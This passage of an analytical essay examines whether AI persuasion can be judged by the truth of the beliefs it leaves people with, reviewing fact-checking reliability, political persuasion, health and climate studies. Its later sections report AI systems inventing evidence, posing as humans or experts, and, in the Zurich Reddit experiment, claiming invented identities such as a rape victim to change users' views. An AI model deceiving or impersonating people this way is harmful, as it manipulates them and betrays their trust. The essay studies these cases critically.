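| 10% | 0.03 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 0.04 | −0.36 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the evidence supports, the expected gain is (b0 − p)² − (b1 − p)², because the part of the score that depends only on *p* cancels out. Omar starts 10 points above *p* and ends 10 points below it, at 0%, so his expected gain is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. Yet once a fact-checker rules the claim false, the same conversation scores 0.04, while the chatbot that stopped at *p* scores only 0.03.

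One answer is that this evens out over many claims. If a hundred people like Omar discuss a hundred claims of this kind, about ten of the claims will be true, and the heavy penalties on those ten will cancel the overconfident chatbot's gains on the other ninety. Its total will be 0, while the careful chatbot's will be 1.

But this works only if the fact-checker recognises the ten true claims. If he rules all hundred false, the overconfident chatbot scores 4 and the careful one scores 3. Squared scores reward matching the verdicts, so a chatbot scores best when people's confidence in a claim equals the probability that the fact-checker will call it true. If he recognises only half of the true claims, a chatbot scores best by leaving people at 5%, although the evidence supports 10%. How well the truth criterion works on uncertain claims therefore depends heavily on how good the fact-checkers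 are.

### How researchers get their verdicts

In the 2024 study, a single professional rated 128 claims. One person couldn't have rated the 466,769 claims in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covers conversations about British politics. GPT-4o picked the claims out of the AI persuaders' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. To check these ratings, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to rate 198 messages. The correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.84, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell perfectly together.

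The correlation is high, but it probably makes the method look better than it is. A constant bias doesn't lower a correlation, so an AI that rated every message 15 points too high would get the same result. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, whereas most claims in the full collection scored well. Raters agree more easily on the order of very different messages than on the order of similar ones. The researchers also compared average scores for whole messages, and errors on individual claims can cancel out in an average. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and none from the March 2025 version, which made a noticeably smaller share of accurate claims.

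An AI grader may find the same falsehoods plausible as the AI it grades, especially when both come from the same company, because they learned from much of the same text. The grader was not simply lenient, since in one experiment it rated more than 30% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as inaccurate. But newer models don't remove the worry. *GauntletScore* (2026) notes that most automated checkers return a single model's judgment. It also reports that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a test of whether they add unsupported claims when summarising a document, which is much the same task as reading web pages and reporting what they show, as a grader does. An older OpenAI model had a lower error rate than any of them.

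Web search helps an AI grader most when a person has already checked the claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models from 0 to 1, giving each of the six labels equal weight. Ordinary models relying only on their training scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of the model's answers with search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. The same search model graded the claims about British politics.

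When DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best scores reached 0.90. They conclude that models can choose the right label when they have good evidence. I would give this result less weight as a test of judgment, since each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict.

 Copying a verdict is much easier than reaching one.

DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, where there is no human verdict for a model to find. *CANDY* (2025), which tested models on Chinese misinformation, concludes that they are unsuited to checking facts without human oversight. But it also finds that people who used GPT-4o with web search judged claims more accurately than people who used web search alone. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) finds that models are particularly weak on factual statements and in less widely represented languages.

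Applying the truth criterion also requires knowing whether the conclusions are true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, the later version of the bunking studies, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a search model from Perplexity to rate both the AI's claims and the theories that participants had named. It rated 91% of the theories false, 2% true and about 7% in between. The false ratings are probably right, since most of these theories are old and famous and a search turns up plenty of rebuttals. For the theories in between, nobody can say whether bunking or debunking moved people towards the truth.

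### When fact-checkers disagree

Human fact-checkers agree with one another more than their critics suggest, at least about clear cases. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, had examined. The two sites gave different ratings to 228 of them, or 30%. Most of these were small differences of degree, and after Lee and colleagues adjusted for them, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

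Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, described a preliminary study in which Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared PolitiFact's ratings with those of *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Lim found that the two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less well on statements that were partly true. This matters little to an evaluator who needs only "true" or "false", but one who scores a chatbot's claims out of 100 may get a 40 from one professional and a 60 from another.

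Fact-checkers also choose different claims. Tucker (2016), in *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions*, reports that seven news organisations checked 81 claims from one presidential debate. They nearly always agreed about the 24 claims that more than one of them checked, but only one organisation checked each of the other 57.

### Verdicts that changed

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares, and fact-checkers who consult the same experts will tend to share the experts' mistakes. In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its lowest rating to a virologist's claim that the virus behind COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. It withdrew the rating in May 2021, because scientists had begun to dispute more widely the assertion that nobody could have engineered the virus. A chatbot that had lowered someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to 5% would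 have earned an accuracy gain of 0.25 in 2020. After the withdrawal, there was no verdict to score it against. (The claim has not since turned out to be true, either.)

In other cases the verdict reversed. In March 2020, the World Health Organization posted on social media, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. By the end of 2021, its own guidance described people catching the disease by inhaling particles in the air. A chatbot that followed the early announcement and moved someone from 60% to 20% confidence in airborne spread would have gained 0.32 points when judged by that announcement and lost 0.48 when judged by the later guidance. Such changes can take much longer. Doctors mostly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found in the early 1980s that a bacterium was involved, and an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health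 did not recommend antibiotics until 1994. For about ten years, an evaluator who relied on expert consensus would have penalised a chatbot for making Marshall's case.

These examples don't show how often experts are wrong. People remember reversals partly because they are unusual, while continued agreement is rarely reported. The error rate matters a lot, though. In the earlier example, Omar is 20% confident in a claim that a fact-checker has ruled false. If such rulings are right 95% of the time, moving him to 0% has an expected gain of 0.02, and moving him to 5%, the ideal figure, has an expected gain of about 0.0225. Treating the ruling as certain therefore loses only about 0.0025. If such rulings are right only 90% of the time, moving him to 0% has no expected gain. So the criterion is safe to use with verdicts on old, thoroughly studied claims, and much less safe with verdicts from the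 first months of a pandemic.

### Scoring against a probability

A defender of the criterion can respond by giving up verdicts of true or false. An evaluator could instead score how well beliefs fit the evidence, by putting the probability that the evidence supports into the formula for the expected gain. The probabilities would need to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the claims given a probability of 10% turn out to be true.

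This fixes much of the problem. The chatbot that pushes Omar to 0% now scores 0, and the one that stops at 10% scores 0.01. The chatbot that correctly explained a positive test to a healthy woman now scores 0.34, instead of the −0.45 it got when scored against the verdict. The evaluator also doesn't have to wait until the truth is known. In March 2020, someone who thought airborne spread was 50% likely would have given −0.08 to the chatbot that followed the WHO.

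A calibrated score would also change what the AI should try to do. In the breaking-news experiments, Gemini argued only for less belief in conspiracy theories. Under this score, it would do equally well to talk to someone who was certain that the gunman had acted alone and explain that investigators hadn't finished looking. The researchers' briefing, which listed open questions, was a step in this direction.

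Getting the probabilities is the hard part. The 0 to 100 ratings in the existing studies can't serve as probabilities because they measure accuracy, and a claim could score 50 either because it is half true or because nobody knows whether it is true. Calibration also requires a track record. Weather forecasters can build one because they learn the next day whether it rained, but theories about assassinations may not be confirmed or refuted for decades, if ever. Two years after the attempt on Trump, the gunman's motives were still unclear.

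A good overall record could also hide a bias. Imagine an evaluator in 1965 whose probabilities were excellent on medicine, weather and sport, but who gave every accusation against the CIA a 1% chance. If the record included enough claims about those other subjects, it would still look well calibrated. A chatbot scored against those probabilities would have earned a gain for talking someone out of the correct suspicion that the CIA had run secret mind-control experiments, and nobody would have found the error for another ten years.

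## Political and moral questions

Scoring against a probability still assumes that a claim is either true or false and that people don't yet know which. Opinions about what ought to be done are harder to score this way. The accuracy gain depends on *v*, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and there is no agreed value of *v* for the belief that a city should lower its speed limit.

### One policy, taken apart

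Facts still matter to political and moral opinions. Suppose a city of 900,000 people is considering cutting its usual speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour, and researchers have settled the two main facts. The lower limit would prevent 30 serious injuries a year and add a million hours a year to people's total travel time. That is about 33,000 hours of delay for each injury prevented.

Ruth would accept up to 50,000 hours of delay to prevent one serious injury, so she supports the lower limit. Samir would accept up to 20,000, so he opposes it. They agree about the injuries, the delays and the arithmetic, so further study of traffic won't settle their disagreement. Neither seems to have made a mistake. Fifty thousand hours is nearly six years of one person's life, or three minutes each for a million people, and reasonable people disagree about how much such small losses matter when they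 add up.

Tessa would accept 40,000 hours per injury prevented. She opposes the limit because she thinks it would prevent only 20 injuries a year, at 50,000 hours each. A chatbot shows her the correct figure, and she changes sides. She now has a true belief about injuries instead of a false one, and an opinion that fits her own values. Another chatbot might persuade Samir without telling him anything new, by getting him to picture an injured child until he too would accept 40,000 hours. An opinion poll would record the same change for both, but only Tessa's includes a belief that an evaluator can check.

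The truth criterion can still help with policy questions if somebody first separates the facts from the values. This can't always be done cleanly, because whether drivers' irritation counts against a traffic policy, and quieter streets in its favor, already depends on what a person values. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality moved from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. A persuader can do something similar by choosing which facts to treat as relevant.

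Some philosophers, called moral realists, would say that Ruth or Samir must be wrong, because moral claims can be true or false just as claims about injuries can. If they are right, *v* exists even for the speed limit, but we still don't know who should determine its value. Any evaluator would have to take a side in the dispute she was scoring. She also couldn't point to a good track record, since no later event settles a moral question the way the next day's weather settles a forecast.

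A few moral questions are easier to judge. Almost everyone would give a failing score to a chatbot that talked someone into approving of slavery. But that case can be scored only because people now agree, and in many places three centuries ago the prevailing opinion would have led to the opposite score. Where people disagree, researchers can measure how far a conversation moved someone's view but not whether the view improved. This applies to the short conversations that shifted people's judgments of right and wrong for at least two weeks.

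### Persuasion on 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study of AI persuasion, collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The stances covered 707 issues, balanced between liberal and conservative positions. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards whichever stance the researchers had assigned to the model. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

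The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or asking about their views before arguing. The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In general, conditions in which the models made more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

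Telling the models to use facts made them less accurate. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. So people who got the fact-heavy version heard roughly twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

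Training made a difference too. In one method, a scoring model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Another method trained models on earlier conversations that had persuaded people. The table shows how each change affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the persuader | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
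| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models with replies chosen by a scoring model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to use invented information instead of facts | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row is the most interesting for the truth criterion. If falsehoods were what persuaded people, a model instructed to invent things should have done better, but it didn't. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of ones it can state accurately.

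The evidence for this is only suggestive. Telling the models to invent information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison might have missed the effect even if lies were quite persuasive. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, since training on persuasive conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

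The result also seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which GPT-4o became less than half as effective at promoting a false theory when the researchers told it to use only accurate claims. The subject probably explains most of the difference, since plenty of true facts support each side of a debate over a speed limit. If so, requiring persuaders to be accurate will restrain them much less in politics than it did with conspiracy theories.

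### Arguing for candidates

Choosing a candidate mixes facts and values even more than judging a single policy does. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for one candidate in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment randomly assigned 2,306 participants to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbots were told to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

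Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate the effect on American voters at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained after a month. By comparison, they estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points.

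The chatbots mostly changed the preferences of people who opposed their candidate. Among people who already supported the candidate, they mainly increased the stated likelihood of voting. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher afterwards, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated theirs 2.4 points higher. Changes in preference and turnout could both affect an election, but a supporter who becomes keener to vote may not have changed any belief about the candidates, so the truth criterion may not apply.

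Lin and colleagues also had a search model from Perplexity rate the accuracy of what the chatbots wrote. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot scored about 22 points lower than the pro-Harris one on a 100-point scale. The chatbot for the more right-wing candidate scored about 5 points lower in Canada and 6 in Poland. On psychedelics, the two sides scored equally well. The researchers then had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the American participants, and the pro-Trump replies were less accurate with every model. David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media (*Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*) that if the internet contains more inaccurate claims from the right than from the left, the models probably picked up the pattern there.

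The grader may have been biased, so the researchers asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans whether they agreed with its verdicts on 80 of the messages. On average, the group agreed with all 80. This is good evidence against a large bias, but it has two limitations. The laypeople saw each verdict before judging it, which may have swayed them, and their average agreement with the least popular verdict was only just above the midpoint of the scale.

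The researchers' example messages also suggest that an accuracy score for a political message can partly rate its opinions, even if nobody intends it to. One pro-Harris message called her a compelling choice for people who want honest and effective leadership, and the grader gave it 100 out of 100. A pro-Trump message called his reaction to being attacked courageous and got 80, partly because the grader considered its view of his leadership subjective. These examples don't prove a slant, since a one-sided pro-Trump message about taxes got 95. But both messages mixed facts with praise, and the grader had to give each one a single score.

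These models made more false claims when they argued for one side, which is a good reason to distrust what they said for that side. But even a perfectly measured gap in accuracy would not show which candidate deserved to win, and someone can have good reasons to vote for the candidate whose chatbot was less accurate.

### When experts supply the answer

Researchers sometimes treat policy opinions as though they had right answers. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans. An earlier version of the paper, also from 2026, defines a misconception as a view out of line with the consensus among orthodox academic economists on one of six policy topics. People moved 1.2 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4, which is a large shift.

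Whether this counts as an accuracy gain depends on what the economists agree about. They are well placed to judge the factual claim that a rent cap reduces the number of flats to let. But if they agree that a city shouldn't cap rents, they have also weighed future tenants against current ones, and economists have no special authority over that. A survey question about policy can easily combine both kinds of judgment.

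Participants also cared about who was correcting them. Those who first read a short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their minds 28% less than those who read no message. Most of the effect remained, so people weren't just following a source they took to be neutral. But an opponent can easily weaken a correction this way without disputing any of its facts.

### Vaccination and climate change

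Judging AI persuasion by whether it leaves people with true beliefs seems safer on vaccination and climate change, where scientists have settled many of the facts. Even on these topics, a conversation can change someone's beliefs, intentions and behavior by quite different amounts.

*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about the climate. Such people often misjudge which personal choices reduce emissions most. Some participants discussed the question with a chatbot that had climate data and instructions to tailor its advice. Others talked to an ordinary chatbot, searched the web or did nothing. Afterwards, everyone ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions and said which they intended to take.

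The tailored chatbot made people's rankings more accurate than the ordinary chatbot did, but not clearly more accurate than a web search did. It also left people with stronger intentions to take high-impact actions than the web search did. In a statistical test, the improvement in people's rankings explained none of the rise in their intentions, so there was no sign that they planned to act because they had learned which actions matter. Support for climate policies did not change, though it was already around 85 out of 100.

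The rankings are a rough measure, so the test may have missed some effect of learning. Still, people who used the chatbot and people who searched the web ended up with similarly accurate beliefs but different intentions. An evaluator who checked only their beliefs would miss this difference. To judge the extra motivation, the evaluator would need to know what produced it, and the study wasn't designed to test that.

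In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to talk with a chatbot instructed to address it. The rest talked with the chatbot about something unrelated, and some of them then received information about the scientific consensus. The most common reservation, held by 15%, was that climate change has natural causes. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policies. Discussing their reservation with the chatbot weakened people's conviction in it and made them more willing to make sacrifices, and 35% to 40% of the effect remained after a month. The average effect combines three kinds of success. Someone who gives up the idea of natural causes has dropped a false belief. Someone who feels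 less overwhelmed may be better off, but feeling overwhelmed wasn't a factual error. Someone who stops worrying about the economy may have learned that the costs are lower than she thought, or may have been talked out of a reasonable concern.

Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes a University of Queensland study in which the changes in sceptics' views after conversations about climate change were small and inconsistent and tended to fade.

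The vaccination studies mostly concern the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and several other cancers. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could persuade American parents and future parents to vaccinate their children, with 7,368 participants in all. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the chatbot raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters on a 100-point scale. A government brochure did about as well. An AI fact-checker rated only 0.4% of the chatbot's 15,559 claims as medically inaccurate.

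Intentions don't always lead to action. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2026), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues gave parents in the US, Canada and the UK either three minutes with a chatbot or at least three minutes with official health materials. Both immediately raised parents' intentions to vaccinate. After 45 days, intentions in the chatbot groups were no higher than among parents who had received nothing, while the official materials still had a modest effect. Neither made parents more likely to report that they had vaccinated their child.

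In a Chinese trial, a chatbot did change behaviour. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports on 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, some of whom could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% of the parents with access had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. They also knew more about vaccines, and nearly half had consulted a health professional about the HPV vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. These parents had access for two weeks rather than three minutes, and consulting a professional gave them a chance to check what the chatbot had told them.

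Most Chinese families pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. Two mothers who love their daughters could accept the same figures on cancer risk, yet one might book the vaccine while the other kept the money for school fees. A doctor might think the second mother was making a mistake, but it wouldn't be a mistake about the vaccine. The truth criterion supports telling both mothers the facts, but it doesn't settle how hard a chatbot should push the second one once she understands them.

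### Checking the claims

Nobody can score a political or moral conclusion for accuracy, so one substitute is to check the claims made in support of it. A persuader may then argue for any policy or candidate, as long as all its claims are accurate. This rule would have excluded a good deal of what the chatbots said about Trump and a fair amount of what they said about British politics.

Requiring AI persuaders to be accurate would rule out little that a careful one might say. Take a proposal to lower a speed limit. A chatbot in favour of the change could say that it would prevent 30 serious injuries a year and add about 11 seconds a day to each resident's travel. A chatbot against it could say that it would waste a million hours a year to spare one resident in 30,000 a serious injury. Both would be fully accurate, since they describe the same two effects, but they would push the same voter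 in opposite directions.

A persuader can slant an accurate account without leaving anything out, but omission makes it easier. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists ways to slant an account through the choice of information, including citing only supportive facts, leaving out the background that explains an event, and dwelling on a policy's costs while ignoring its benefits. Presentation can slant it further. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort accurate information, draws on research into paltering (misleading people with true statements) and on earlier experiments in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers changed how people interpreted them.

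Slanting accurate information isn't always bad. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science*, a language model reworded the headlines of climate articles to suit sceptics' perspectives without making them false. In an experiment with 2,000 people, these headlines got more bookmarks and upvotes, especially from the most sceptical. Most people would probably welcome that, because it drew readers to accurate articles. But an accuracy score wouldn't distinguish this rewording from an equally factual one that a tobacco company might commission.

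### Balancing the sides

If slanting is the problem, balance might be the remedy, and this is partly why AI companies have adopted rules of political neutrality. But balance is hard to define. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures it by whether people on both sides of an issue approve of an AI's response. Averaged over all the issues, approval on each side fell by less than 10% when people read a balanced response instead of one that favored their view. Ratings of fairness hardly fell. The models' default responses did worse, and approval of them fell more among conservatives than among liberals.

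This is encouraging, because it suggests people can recognise a fair account of a question on which they have a firm opinion. Some issues were much harder. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, and on cutting police budgets, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Many issues also did not fit neatly on a scale from liberal to conservative, so the evaluator has to decide which two groups to balance, and the results will depend on that choice.

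Training a chatbot for approval can also reward vagueness about facts. Suppose many opponents of the speed limit believe that it would prevent no injuries. They will like a response less if it gives the correct figure of 30. A chatbot trained to please both sides equally would learn to be vague about the injuries, and Tessa would never find out that she was wrong. The sensible answer is to balance the values and state the facts plainly, but that again requires agreement on which parts are factual. It also matters whose approval counts. A survey of American voters in 1850 would have balanced the views of supporters and opponents of slavery without including anyone who was enslaved.

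*Polistemics* (2026) compared how well models treat different political parties in Germany and the Netherlands. When the models had good information, the German parties all scored between 94% and 99%. When the information was poor, the gaps grew, and with the Chinese model Qwen, Die Linke fell 28 points below the others. The gaps came mostly from how faithfully the models reported a party's position and how well they conveyed uncertainty, and little from taking sides. A model with no political preference can therefore treat a party worse because it has less information about that party. Small and new parties are especially at risk. For example, the German party BSW had given reasons for its position on only 17 of the 38 policy statements, which left the models with little to report on the rest.

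### The strongest case for each side

A more demanding idea is that an AI should present the strongest case for every position and let the person decide. This suits Ruth and Samir well, because Ruth would hear why small delays to a million people might matter and Samir would hear why they might not outweigh a child's injury. The conversation could be good even if neither changed their mind. This approach also addresses Mill's complaint about people who know only their own side.

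Having an AI argue both sides assumes that it can argue equally well for each. In the election experiments, chatbots with the same instructions made far more false claims for one candidate than for the other, and the 12 other models had the same weakness. If a model makes a worse case for one position, a reader may wrongly conclude that the position itself is weak. More practice or better training might fix this, but somebody would still have to judge when the two cases were equally good. The persuasion studies suggest that judging by how many people each case persuades would favour long lists of facts, some of them wrong.

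Someone must also decide which positions the chatbot should present a case for. The speed limit debate has more than two sides, since a traffic engineer might prefer to narrow the roads and a cyclist might want to ban cars from the centre. A chatbot can't present every option, and users will tend to overlook those it leaves out. Presenting two positions side by side also suggests that they have roughly equal merit. This treats Ruth and Samir fairly, but it misrepresents the evidence if one position depends on a false claim about injuries.

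The idea also doesn't settle whether open advocacy is acceptable. People accept that a canvasser will argue for one party, provided they know whom she represents. The participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. A rule that every AI must present all sides would forbid a campaign from running such a chatbot, even if it were honest and clearly labelled. That rule needs a separate argument for why an AI should have less freedom than a canvasser.

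### What people conclude after deliberating

*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers another way to judge persuasion on questions without an agreed correct answer. In a deliberative poll, organisers gather a representative group of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss an issue in small groups with access to experts, and record how their opinions change. The benchmark compares those changes with the ones language models cause. People talked with a model for about ten minutes, and the researchers measured their views on 65 questions about American politics and AI policy from earlier deliberative polls. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

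Across the questions, the models tended to move people in the same direction as deliberation had. Using deliberation as the benchmark comes close to a practical version of Tarsney's test, which compares people's beliefs with those they would endorse if they had all the available information and time to think. It also doesn't require the developer to supply the right answer. But deliberation had brought Republicans and Democrats closer together, while the conversations with the models left them as far apart as before. Part of the value of deliberating may come from listening to people who disagree, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't provide.

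Any flaws in the original polls, such as briefing materials that left out an important option, also affect the test, which relies on opinions that people formed before recent events. The test also uses averages, so even if deliberation moved the public 5 points towards a lower speed limit, that doesn't show that Samir should have moved at all. Like the accuracy gain, it doesn't measure how a chatbot produced the shift, so flattery could score as well as honest argument.

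## True beliefs produced by deception or pressure

A persuader can invent evidence or pretend to be someone else and still leave people with a true belief. A test that looks only at how opinions changed misses these tactics, just as it misses flattery. Researchers have measured how well invented evidence and impersonation work, sometimes while studying something else.

### False claims for a true conclusion

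In the first two bunking studies, the AI that argued against conspiracy theories was allowed to invent evidence, as was the AI that argued for them. It had less need to, since nearly all the theories were false, but it still made some false claims. In the third study, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims. The table gives the results for people who heard the case against their theory. Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false if a search model rated its accuracy below 40 out of 100.

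| Version of GPT-4o | Share of its claims that were false | Fall in belief (points) | Accuracy gain for someone who starts at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 11.8% | 12.1 | 0.12 |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | 4.5% | 12.9 | 0.13 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.0% | 11.0 | 0.11 |

Belief fell by amounts too similar to tell apart, so all three versions score about the same on the truth criterion, even though one made false claims almost three times as often as another.

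Checking whether each claim is true does reveal the difference. The AI made about a dozen checkable claims about the theory in each conversation. If the false claims were spread randomly across conversations, about 20% of the conversations in the first row would contain none, compared with about 60% in the last row. False claims probably cluster, which would raise both percentages. But under the random assumption, a rule that allowed no false claims would also reject about 40% of the conversations in which the AI was told to be accurate, and the search model may have misjudged some of those claims. An evaluator would have to decide how many false claims to tolerate.

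The researchers' debriefing came close to applying the truth criterion. In the first three studies, they corrected false claims only for people who had heard the case *for* a theory, so someone who had heard the case against chemtrails could go home believing an invented figure about aircraft exhaust. This is understandable, since the consent form had warned everyone that some information might be inaccurate, and believing in chemtrails seems worse than being wrong about exhaust. The false claims probably weren't what changed people's minds, since participants in Study 4 who had heard the case against their theories still doubted them after a correction. But none of the studies measured whether people believed the false claims.

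### A false label

People can also hear accurate arguments while being wrong about who is making them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) studied 955 people who each had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The model argued against a belief the person had described, either a conspiracy theory or another idea that most experts reject. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", without saying that the expert was human.

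Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and labelling the partner an expert made no detectable difference. Among people who had been promised an expert, 45% later clearly described their partner as human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out under the expert label (47.5%, against 42.7%), but the result held even when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

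Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuade people regardless of who seems to be presenting them. Even so, many participants left with a new false belief, that a human expert had taken the time to discuss their ideas with them. The accuracy gain doesn't include that belief because it only measures confidence in the theory. Participants also used a slightly narrower vocabulary when they thought they were writing to an AI. If people adapt what they write to the listener, they may also tell a supposed expert things that they would not tell a company's software.

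Information about an argument's source also helps people decide how far to trust it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive and made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The warning may have been unfair, but people evidently use such information when they have it, so a false label misleads them.

The label didn't affect how much people's beliefs changed in Boissin's experiment, but it did in a later one. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and had most of them debate a pandemic conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew it was an AI. The researchers told others they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.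 To make this believable, they wrote backstories, delayed the replies, added spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours.

Confidence fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a human. Claude had the same instructions in both groups, so the arguments should have been much alike. For someone who began at 80%, a fall to 73% is an accuracy gain of 0.11 and a fall to 67% is a gain of 0.19. By the truth criterion, lying to people about whom they were debating was therefore better than telling them. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this seemed to explain much of the extra change. If so, some of them changed their minds because they falsely believed they were debating a neutral person.

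The advantage of the false label may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in that group. If those 87 had moved as much as the people who knew about the AI, including them would cut the advantage from about 6 points to 4. If they had not moved at all, the advantage would be under 2 points. The AI also wrote in a less polite, more human style in both groups, which may have put off people who expected a machine. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result conflicts with Boissin's because health matters more to people personally, or because people have grown warier of chatbots.

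### Invented people on Reddit

Ballot's participants had agreed to take part in studies that might deceive them. Claude had instructions to admit that it was an AI if asked, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end. The members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, had none of these protections.

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts run by AI to reply to these posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft of their results, describes the method. For some posts, a model read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could appeal to someone like them. The system wrote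 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. The account then waited a while before posting it, as a person would. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it wasn't harmful.

The accounts also described invented personal experiences. In their announcement to the forum, available as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators gave examples of an AI posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care abroad. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. In the draft's analysis of 478 posts, 18% of tailored replies and 17% of untailored ones earned a delta, compared with 3% of human replies.

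The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI can be in a real setting, and they counted every delta as a success, whether or not the new opinion was closer to the truth. The draft's example thread is about whether teachers should earn more if their subject is short of staff, a question with no agreed answer. So the experiment can't show that invented identities lead people to the truth. It also can't show how much the identities helped, because the researchers had no comparison group of accounts that admitted to being AI.

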